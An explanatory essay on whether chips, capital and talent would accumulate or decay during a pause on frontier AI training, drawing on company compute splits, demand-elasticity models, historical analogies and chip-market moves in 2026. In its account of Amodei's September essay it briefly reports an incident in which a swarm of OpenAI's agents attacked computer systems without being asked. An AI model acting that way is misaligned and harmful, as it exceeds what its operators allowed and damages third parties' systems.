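# Whether chips, investment and talent accumulate or decay during an AI pause

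## The argument that a pause builds up unused capacity, and the reply

An AI pause, or halt, is a binding stop on frontier training, which means building AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when thousands of scientists and executives signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. It returned with more force in 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to forbid the construction of data centers. In November, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026)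 and urged a pause on AI research as soon as possible.

One objection to a pause is that chips, money and skilled people would accumulate during it, and AI companies would then use everything at once when it ended, producing a sudden jump in capability. Supporters of a pause answer that this accumulation would never happen, because with frontier training forbidden, customers would order fewer chips, manufacturers would stop building factories and researchers would find other work. Booms, bans and collapses in other industries offer evidence about both predictions.

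### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a web of adjustable numbers. Developers first experiment on small models to learn which designs and data work. They then gather and filter huge amounts of text, code and images and start a training run. The network predicts a piece of the data, software adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats for weeks or months. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use "capabilities research" to cover the experiments, data generation, training and the internal running of models for these purposes. Running a trained model, for example to answer customers, is called inference.

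Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Accelerators are chips designed to do this, and the best known are the data-center graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, make them in fabs. A fab costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and equip, and has to run close to full to earn that money back. The finished accelerators go into data centers. The largest draw as much electricity as a city, so their owners also need power plants and grid connections.

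The chain depends on investment. *Is a compute crunch coming*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment supplied about one percentage point of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. The chain also depends on people, because keeping a training run going across many thousands of chips takes some tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully record.

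Most accelerators can either train models or serve customers, and their owners can switch them between the two far faster than anyone can build new ones. Chips that serve customers during a pause therefore count as latent capacity even though they are in use. Latent capacity includes all the chips, factories, power, money and skills that companies could use for frontier training if the law allowed it.

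### The argument in three premises

An overhang is capacity that builds up unused while a limit holds and that people could use quickly once the limit ends. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), on the blog Second Thoughts, gives the World Wide Web as an example. The Web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly because offices and homes already had computers, many of them with modems.

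The argument is that the inputs to frontier training keep growing during a pause and that developers can put them to use quickly afterwards. Capability would then jump instead of rising gradually, giving the people who have to test the new models, or adapt to them, less time at each level. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI development, added in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that this requires the limit to end suddenly or developers to evade it. If governments raise the limit gradually, they also release the accumulated capacity gradually.

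In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander summarised a debate on pausing AI in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. He wrote that a six-month pause might slow the search for better algorithms very slightly, but "it wouldn't slow hardware progress at all", and that companies would then rush to exploit six months of better chips at once. He was probably close to right about six months, since chips reaching customers in that time come from designs and factories that already exist. The claim does not extend to a halt of several years, which is long enough for a manufacturer to cancel a fab or drop a chip design. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, did apply the argument to long halts. By Alexander's account, Barnett thought an indefinite pause would either collapse and release a disastrous overhang or need ever harsher international pressure to survive.

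The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the worry in a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence. He listed several ways a pause could go wrong. In one, AI development stops while hardware and algorithms keep improving, so the end of the pause brings explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. In the extreme version, the pause lasts until people can build dangerous models on consumer equipment. Bostrom stipulated that hardware would keep improving and gave no reason to expect it. One critic replied that such a pause would have failed, because a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms.

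Some supporters of slowing AI share the concern. The AI Futures Project warned in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that long international agreements can leave behind "dry tinder", large amounts of computing power that nobody is using to improve AI. If the agreement dissolved, that computing power could feed a very fast takeoff. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard.

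There is little unused computing capacity at present. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who opposes a pause, observed in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that AI breakthroughs have kept arriving at the edge of what existing chips can support, so hardware still limits what developers can do. Any large store of unused capacity would have to build up during the pause.

There is a separate dispute about how dangerous the jump would be. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, replies that an overhang may appear even without a pause, because once a training run ends, the chips used for it are free to run great numbers of copies of the new model. *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a 2026 reply to Leicht, treats the overhang as minor compared with the acceleration it expects when AI systems replace human researchers. The industrial and scientific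 cases below cannot settle how dangerous the jump would be. They are evidence about whether the inputs keep growing, and about how quickly those inputs could be reused only where that depends on restarting a plant or rebuilding a team.

### The reply that every input would slow

The fullest reply, written in August 2023 and published later, appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many writers worry about AI risk. The author argued that better AI comes from several inputs and that a halt would lower demand for almost all of them. Chip companies would spend less on research and new production lines, and they would make fewer chips. AI research and supporting infrastructure would receive less money, and fewer people would enter the field. A spike in progress after the halt would be plausible if only one input had been held back, but when all of them slow together, each becomes a bottleneck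 once work resumes.

Some of the work also has to happen in order, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. A developer may therefore need nearly as long to work through an overhang after a halt as it would have needed to make the same progress without a halt. This affects the author's assessment of the risk, because many people who fear an overhang also expect the last stretch before superintelligence to take only a couple of years anyway. If they are right, a pause loses valuable time only if developers use up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

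The author cited the accelerator shortage of 2023 as evidence. Chip makers were expanding cautiously even during a boom, and they would surely be more cautious if their largest customers disappeared. Commenters interpreted the shortage differently. One attributed it to physical limits on how fast anyone can build things and to a near-monopolist's ordinary incentive to keep supply tight. The effect of a halt depends on which explanation is right. Suppose factories can make 100 chips a month and customers want 150. A halt that removes 40 of those orders shortens the queue but leaves the factories full, while one that removes 80 leaves capacity for 30 chips a month unused.

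Physical limits remain. In *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI assumed that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computing power adds a year to the time needed to obtain the next. Long lead times support both sides of the argument. Orders placed before a halt keep arriving for a while after it starts, but a manufacturer that cancels a project early in the halt cannot quickly make up the loss when the halt ends.

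The commenters also objected that frontier training is only one use for chips. Nvidia grew by selling graphics cards for video games, and people would go on running existing AI models, perhaps in robots as well as on screens. One commenter assumed that chips, algorithms and budgets would all keep improving, and estimated that a training run after three years would be 32,000 times larger. The author replied that such estimates leave out the link between planned production and expected sales.

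Demand from games now gives the argument only weak support, because AI data centers have become a much larger market for Nvidia's chips. Demand for inference gives it stronger support. The technology analyst Ben Thompson repeated in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, use so much computing that the world needs all the capacity under construction. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. However, both observations were made while better models kept appearing, and Thompson traces the surge in agents to one such release in November 2025. If no new models came, demand might flatten, or it might keep rising for years as customers learned to use the models they already had.

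Investors could leave faster than chips wear out. Even Leicht, who opposes a pause, doubted in his answer to *contra leicht on ai pauses* that today's financial and corporate structure would survive one, because the market depends on continued construction. He expected AI developers to take a substantial hit and some of their computing power to go to other uses. His objection is that the pursuit of advanced AI would resume later in a different and perhaps less favorable form, which could happen even with a smaller stock of chips.

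The commenters thought the reply exaggerated a pause's effect on talent. One guessed that a pause would deter newcomers only if it lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue. That commenter also expected existing commitments to protect spending on hardware research for the first few years. Neither the author nor the commenters offered data on careers, so both sides relied on intuition about talent.

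### A search for overhangs in other technologies

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for precedents in 21 case studies of technological progress that AI Impacts had compiled and in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's cost and output over time. He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found this pattern, he asked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

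Heninger found no good example. The nearest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War turned industry to other work, and it did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a car with a jet engine first took the record. Two years of very fast gains followed, but they fell short of the earlier trend. Optical cables showed the expected shape more exactly, but their pause came from the technology itself, because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work. Particle accelerators also stalled when old designs could not be improved much further. For alcohol under American Prohibition, he could not find comparable cost data, and people drank less after the ban than before it.

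Readers suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a possible example, since treaties limited warships and the United States later built them very quickly. Heninger judged the tonnage figures too unreliable to use, and added that the size of a fleet depends mostly on the international situation. A naval historian in the discussion similarly said that America built so many aircraft carriers because it was at war.

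The survey is weak evidence about AI because overhang requires an input that keeps getting better or cheaper for reasons unconnected with the halted technology, and most of the cases lacked one. AI Impacts had already written that a good analogue would need something like training compute that rises until an outside event interrupts it, and doubted that history contained any. Among Heninger's cases, the land speed record comes closest to this. Air forces and airlines paid for jet engines and racing drivers bought almost none, so the engines kept improving while the record stood still. His negative result is therefore better evidence about the importance of other buyers for the input than about halts in general. Heninger made the same point about AI, which is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for some other accelerators.

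### Growth since the first day, and growth without a halt

Many disputes about overhang come from comparing the same stock of chips with two different things. The installed stock is the total computing performance of all accelerators in place at a given time. Call it *S*₀ on the day a halt begins, *S*ₕ on the day it ends, and *S*ₙ on that same later day in a world that never had a halt. Opponents of a pause look at *S*ₕ/*S*₀, and if it exceeds one they say that capacity has accumulated. Supporters look at *S*ₕ/*S*ₙ, and if it falls below one they say that capacity has decayed. Both can be right:

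*S*₀ < *S*ₕ < *S*ₙ

Without a pause, a stock of 100 units that doubles every year would reach 800 after three years. If it reached only 250 under a pause, it would be two and a half times its original size but 69% smaller than it would have been. If developers could use the whole stock for training as soon as the pause ended, they would gain about sixteen months of ordinary growth in a single step, but they would still be about twenty months behind the path without a pause. A commenter on Heninger's survey made the same distinction, arguing that an overhang need not mean catching up, since a paused world can remain behind and still have one unusually eventful year when the pause ends.

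Even if chips accumulate during a pause, AI capability may not fully catch up afterwards. AI Impacts sketched two simple models. In one, developers return to the underlying curve of progress as soon as the limit ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so everything afterwards arrives late by the length of the pause. AI Impacts thought the truth was somewhere in between and gave two reasons to doubt full recovery. A very large training run goes better if the team completed one a tenth of the size the year before, and each new model brings in revenue, data and recruits that help produce the next.

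### Four kinds of halt

How far the stock falls below the path it would have followed without a pause depends heavily on what the law forbids. The narrowest proposal is a cap on the largest training runs. Participants in the debate that Alexander summarised mostly had in mind such a cap, which would ban models that take more computing power to train than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and leave smaller models either unrestricted or subject to a regulator. Companies could still run experiments, refine algorithms and serve customers, and they would have good reason to keep buying chips. One LessWrong commenter, who found the reply persuasive for a thorough pause on research, thought such a cap would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

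A cap on all capabilities research would also limit experiments and data generation. Larsen and Dean propose restricting such work to a small share of each company's computing, with audited disclosures showing how the rest is used. In the strictest version, which AI Futures Project describes as a stopgap, companies would have to devote all their computing to outside customers and leave any unused capacity idle. Demand for chips would then depend only on inference. The group still expects some preparation for the restart to continue, because engineers would keep making inference more efficient and companies might stockpile training data beforehand.

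If a pause also covered deployment, companies could not serve their models to customers, and the chips would earn nothing unless their owners found a non-AI use for them. Few people propose this as a lasting policy, but AI Futures Project thinks something close to it could happen for a time if governments agreed to an international halt without preparing for it. Governments might have to shut down most of their GPUs because they could not check what each data center was doing.

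A stop on chip production would reduce the supply directly. Chips already installed could keep running, but the stock would shrink as they failed. One commenter on LessWrong preferred this to any limit on training, because a five-year delay to a large factory is much harder to make up than a delay in software. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill applies to the data centers that house the chips, and Leicht expects it would crash the AI market. Neither measure relies on lower demand for chips to limit capacity. The effect of a cap on training or research would depend on how many of the chips now sold go to that work, and on whether other buyers would take them.

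## How much chip demand a training halt would remove

At the AI companies that have released figures, capabilities research uses the largest share of accelerators, followed by serving customers. Safety work uses a smaller share and includes research and the automated filters that check conversations for misuse. The remaining chips are idle because they are spares, need repair or have only just arrived. A halt on capabilities research would free the chips used for it. How far chip demand would then fall depends on how many chips are freed and who else wants them.

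### How companies divide their computing

The best evidence comes from company spending. In October 2026 Anthropic published its Form S-1, which a company files before first selling shares to the American public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers in those months at $2.4 billion, about 27% of that total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) likewise reports that most of the money went to research and less than a third to serving customers.

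Kahn puts the cost of research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion. That is more than the whole bill in the EconoTimes report, so the two numbers must cover different costs. If research cost $9.7 billion on top of the $2.4 billion, the customers' share would be about 20%.

The share of spending that goes to serving customers has fallen. Anthropic's cost of serving them rose 135% in a year, which implies about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of a $2.3 billion total. Research spending grew faster, even though revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period.

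Epoch AI estimated that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 as a whole went to research and 40% to inference. The research figure comes from a press report that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure, $2.7 billion, from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%. It calls the result somewhat speculative.

OpenAI's most recent public split between research and serving customers is older, from 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing that year. Press reports put its cloud spending at $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so research took roughly 74%. Research's share would be lower if the total included the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which OpenAI did not pay for. OpenAI's cloud spending reached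 $16.3 billion in 2025, and it has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, but there is no public breakdown of either sum comparable to Anthropic's.

Even the total computing available to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and its own products. Applying Anthropic's split to Google would probably give a poor estimate, because Google uses AI to answer an enormous number of search queries.

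| Company and period | Research | Serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | at most 26% | Estimated research cost against reported cloud spending |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | Press reports of training cost and margin |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | up to 73% | about 27% | Share-sale filing |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79% | 21% | Share-sale filing |
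| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Share-sale filing |

Epoch AI also examined the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two small Chinese developers. Their research shares are high partly because they sold little. A halt on capabilities research would free somewhat less than the table suggests, because the research column also includes safety research and companies pay for idle chips too.

A ban on large training runs alone would remove far less chip demand than a halt to all research computing. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 paid for the final training runs of released models. This was 7% of the company's cloud spending. The rest of the $5 billion went to experiments, generating training data and basic research.

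Frontier developers are also only part of the market. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If they had 45% and devoted two-thirds of it to research, frontier research would occupy about 30% of the world's accelerators. Frontier research probably accounts for a higher share of new orders, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than everyone else. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

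### The proposal to move chips to customers

The cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November 2026 would move computing from capabilities research to other uses rather than shut it down. Any computing job that makes models more capable would count toward the cap, even if it also helped with safety.

The percentages come from an illustrative example for the AI Futures Project and do not measure any company. They do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

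| Use of computing | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The starting point is close to the spending figures above. In the second column, however, customers absorb most of the freed chips and the idle share does not change. They would have to use 2.7 times as much of the company's computing as before. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. Their estimate concerns research speed, so a chip manufacturer could not use it to predict whether customers would absorb the freed chips.

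### Who would use the freed chips

Suppose a halt ends all frontier research and frees 30% of the world's accelerators. Developers that own their chips use them to serve more customers or rent them out. Developers that rent chips let their contracts lapse, and the cloud companies look for new renters. The extra supply lowers rental prices, which makes inference cheaper to provide. Competition then pushes down the price of inference, and customers use more of it.

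How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. There seems to be no good measurement of it for AI inference, so the numbers that follow are assumptions. Let *p* be the new price as a fraction of the old one and *ε* the elasticity. If other users occupied 70 chips before the halt, they now want

70 × *p*^(−*ε*)

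chips, and they fill all 100 once the price has fallen to *p* = 0.7^(1/*ε*).

Owners keep an existing chip running as long as its rent covers electricity, repairs and staff, which we assume cost 20% of the rent before the halt. Electricity is a small part of that rent. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.45 kilowatts, which costs about 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for that much computing in 2024. A new chip must also earn back its purchase price, so we assume companies buy one only if they expect at least 75% of the pre-halt rent.

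| Elasticity | Price at which customers would use all 100 chips | Chips in use | Are new chips worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% of the old price, too low to cover running costs | 82 | No |
| 0.5 | 49% of the old price | 100 | No |
| 1.5 | 79% of the old price | 100 | Yes |

With an elasticity of 0.1, owners switch chips off once the price falls to 20% of its old level, leaving 18 idle. With an elasticity of 1.5, a modest price cut is enough to keep every chip in use, and buying new ones is still profitable. On these assumptions, chips sit idle only if the elasticity is below about 0.22, and new purchases are profitable only if it is above about 1.24. Between those values, all the existing chips keep running but buying more is unprofitable. Busy data centers during a halt would therefore be poor evidence that companies were still ordering chips.

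Anthropic's inference prices need not fall in step with chip rents, though the example assumes they do. The $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers was only 15% of its revenue, so if rents halved and it passed on exactly that saving, its prices would fall by about 7%. Deeper cuts would come out of its margin, but a company that must pay for thousands of freed chips anyway would have good reason to make them, especially if its rivals were in the same position.

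### Unmet demand in 2026

Demand can also grow without a price cut. Epoch AI's finding that demand was outpacing supply is based on two estimates from May 2026. The number of tokens customers want was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a given model was growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, demand would absorb the 30 freed chips in about four months. If demand only doubled each year and nobody added chips, this would take about six months. If demand stopped growing, only lower prices could bring the freed chips back into use.

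The tenfold figure is a weak guide to how many chips customers need, because developers keep finding ways to produce tokens with less computing. Epoch AI also calculated how many output tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips, which made up about 40% of all AI computing at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran one large open model. They could produce about 20 billion a second for ordinary questions, and 500 million a second for agents that read very long documents or stretches of code before each reply. Epoch AI's estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion a second.

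That calculation assigns every chip to inference, much as a halt on research would. It suggests that the existing stock could serve everyone who uses AI for search and short conversations, with capacity left over. Any lasting shortage would have to come from demand for agents. Epoch AI bases its upper estimates of demand on companies that already use AI heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple allows some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. It is still uncertain whether software engineers everywhere will use AI this heavily.

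Price evidence is suggestive at best. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, and that total spending kept climbing as computing became cheaper. It called this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. That pattern would imply a price elasticity above one if nothing else had changed. But the models also improved as costs fell, so nobody can tell from total spending how much of the extra use came from lower prices.

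### If customers are paying for new models

There remains the objection that demand might flatten without new models, and chip orders with it.

OpenAI's results give this objection some support. Its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the rebound from slower growth to demand for the company's newer models and business products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also credits aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents, so the new models were one of several causes.

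Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the same three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. This shows that customers move to whichever company has the better model. If a halt bound every developer, no rival would pull ahead, so customers would have less reason to switch. Their total spending might still level off, but competition between two growing companies is poor evidence of whether it would.

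Revenue could fall quickly if customers lost interest. According to Kahn, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's obligations last much longer. It has committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases, and must pay much of that even if its customers use little. These contracts would keep chips arriving for some time after a halt began, and would leave Anthropic with a bill that it expects to pay out of rapid growth. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash, enough to pay for more than three years of computing at the late-2026 rate but far less than the full commitments.

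Lenders also depend on expected growth. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's American data centers, and investors arranged much of it before the company's revenue surged in 2026. They were lending against future income, since the largest developers plan projects that cost much more than their current profits. Flat revenue might be enough to keep existing chips running, but it would give lenders little reason to finance the next data center. The objection is therefore strong for new chip orders, because a halt could end the expectation of growth long before it emptied a data center.

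### What the proposals do to chip supply

These proposals differ on what should happen to the chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, wants the United States to keep adding chips while it paces frontier research. He defines pacing as running that research below its maximum speed, for example under a cap on research computing, while companies go on deploying AI. He thinks the country can pace research because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China and could use the chips for AI workers across the economy and the military. The plan is meant to produce a large stock of chips, which would still be in working order if the cap were lifted.

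Larsen and Dean's proposal also does not restrict chip supply. Developers would still have a reason to order chips if they could use them to serve customers, provided that demand for inference holds up. Some proposals would apply a cap only when a model failed a safety test or crossed a capability threshold. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a company might then be restricted one week and unrestricted the next. A restricted developer would want to keep its chips, because it might soon be allowed to use them for research again.

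Lifland would rather limit research computing than training runs alone. He argues that delaying only the runs would create a software overhang, meaning better methods that no model yet used. Developers would keep buying chips, so hardware would accumulate too.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that seeks an international ban on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that restricts chips and their production directly. Governments would move large groups of chips into monitored facilities and supervise the manufacture of new ones. They could then limit the total number of chips even if customers wanted more inference, which a cap on research cannot do. Larsen and Dean name the institute's agreement as one of the regimes that could follow their year of reallocation. Chip orders would then continue during that first year, so the treaty would have to cover more chips than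 existed when the cap began.

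## Investors and chip orders after the September 2026 calls to slow down

How much a halt would cut chip orders depends partly on what the people paying for data centers expect. Some of those expectations showed in September 2026, when chip shares fell on the first trading day after the heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower progress.

### The essay and the sell-off

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. His plan would put independent evaluators inside each company, have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and speed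 limits, and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, soon agreed with the calls to slow down. Altman added that slowing down did not mean stopping, and President Trump replied that America could not slow down, according to the Chinese news summary *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”* (罗, 2026).

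Asian markets opened first on Monday, September 14. SK Hynix and Samsung, Korean companies that make much of the memory used with accelerators, closed down 6.35% and 4.05% (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns*). SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell by more than 10%. Analysts cited in Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026) attributed that drop to a report that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, so the drop is poor evidence about chip demand.

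In New York, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 5.86%. This was its worst day since July 1, and all 30 companies lost value, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Nvidia fell 3.36%. In *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 郑 (2026) calculated that this took $177 billion off the company's market value.

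Chip shares had been falling well before the essay. American chip shares were already 14% below their June high, according to 财联社's *AI领头羊”放慢节奏影响几何* (2026), a Chinese wire report. The chip index's closing levels imply a larger drop, of about 19%. Nvidia lost 8.32% over the five trading days ending September 14, more than half of it before the weekend.

Investors had other bad news that Monday. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time since 2023, oil cost more than $100 a barrel, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at about 92%, according to *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026). These pressures probably explain part of the fall in chip shares, but are unlikely to explain most of it, because the S&P 500, an index of large American companies in every industry, lost only 0.48%. Shares in computer security companies also rose sharply,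 which makes sense if investors were taking the safety warnings seriously.

### Why many analysts expected orders to hold

Before markets opened, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that market watchers expected chip shares to dip briefly, with little lasting effect, because demand for chips, energy and computing still exceeded supply. A Chinese business report, 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), said the research firm Bernstein agreed, arguing that a slowdown is different from a pause and that inference now drives more of the demand for AI chips.

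Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund company Global X, told the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社) that slower research would not change spending on chips and power. He said it would lengthen the research cycle and let companies put more money into selling existing products. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank expected projects already under way to protect the makers of memory, networking, cooling and power equipment. Dan Ives, a technology analyst who is usually optimistic about the industry, thought rival developers would use the time to catch up and China would not slow down. *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) reports similar confidence among people in the chip industry, although they have an obvious interest in that view.

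Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that if progress really slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their capital spending fell, so they would have more cash. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it stopped adding warehouses and kept using the ones it had. Nvidia and the companies that build data centers for rent would bear the loss.

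Share prices that morning fitted Luria's account fairly well. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which buy enormous numbers of chips, rose by 1.4% to 2%, while companies that sell chips fell. Amazon is also a major buyer, but it lost about 1.6%.

Leung and Luria disagree, but existing data centers could stay busy under either forecast. New orders would depend on how quickly customers' demand grew.

Luria also doubted that any slowdown was happening. He said the AI companies had announced no moratorium on training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". He and Bernstein could both be right, because he was describing a real slowdown and Bernstein was describing the mild one that Amodei had proposed.

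### Chip shares through the autumn

The PHLX Semiconductor Index recovered from its September fall and had reached 13,217.82 by October 6, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). That was about 12% above its level on the Friday before the essay. Much larger swings followed, and reporters linked them to other events.

| Date in 2026 | Change in the chip index | Main news at the time |
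|---|---|---|
| September 14 | −5.86% | Calls to slow AI, bond yields and oil prices |
| October 6 to 16 | −15.7% | Cost of borrowing for AI projects |
| November 5 | −12.25% | Election results and votes against data centers |
| November 23 | +14.03% | Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive |
| December 4 | −6.40% | Report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing |

In October, investors worried mainly about the cost of AI financing, EconoTimes reported in *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026). Holloway's *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%* (2026) singled out the credit of CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centers that it rents to AI developers. In November, the index lost more than half of its 14% gain within a day of Huang's return, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*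 (2026).

The December fall followed a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target. Ehsan (2026) explained in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* that revenue from AI software pays for data centers, whose owners then order processors, memory and equipment. The SOX closed that day at 9,362.48, about 36% below its June record and 21% below its level before Amodei's essay. It had fully recovered between the essay and the December fall, so the essay alone is a weak explanation for the later losses.

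### Chip sales and postponed data centers

A chip maker's share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, but its sales depend on orders customers placed months earlier. Its share price and sales can therefore move in opposite directions for a long time.

Worldwide chip sales reached $172.58 billion in September 2026, almost two and a half times the $69.93 billion of a year earlier, according to industry association data in EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). Third-quarter sales were 24.1% higher than second-quarter sales. The association published these figures on November 3, two days before the chip index had its worst fall of the autumn.

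The September figure is good evidence that demand was strong when the calls to slow down began, but almost no evidence of their effect, because customers had ordered most of those chips long before. The total also counts dollars rather than chips, so higher prices would raise it too. In late August, Nvidia told investors to expect revenue growth of about 70% in its 2028 financial year, which covers most of 2027. That forecast is equally weak evidence of the calls' effect, because Nvidia made it more than two weeks before the essay.

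By November there were signs of trouble in data center construction. Chen (2026) reported in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* that data centers were late, power was short, permits were slow, and hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending might be deferred. On November 3, American voters backed many candidates and ballot measures seeking to restrict data centers. The next day, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States would be harder and that every large cloud company was considering sites abroad.

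Ives then revised his outlook. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quoted his estimate that companies would drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States. He expected growth in capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, but he still thought the largest technology companies would easily spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Under his forecast, spending would grow more slowly but remain very high, so the number of chips in place would still increase.

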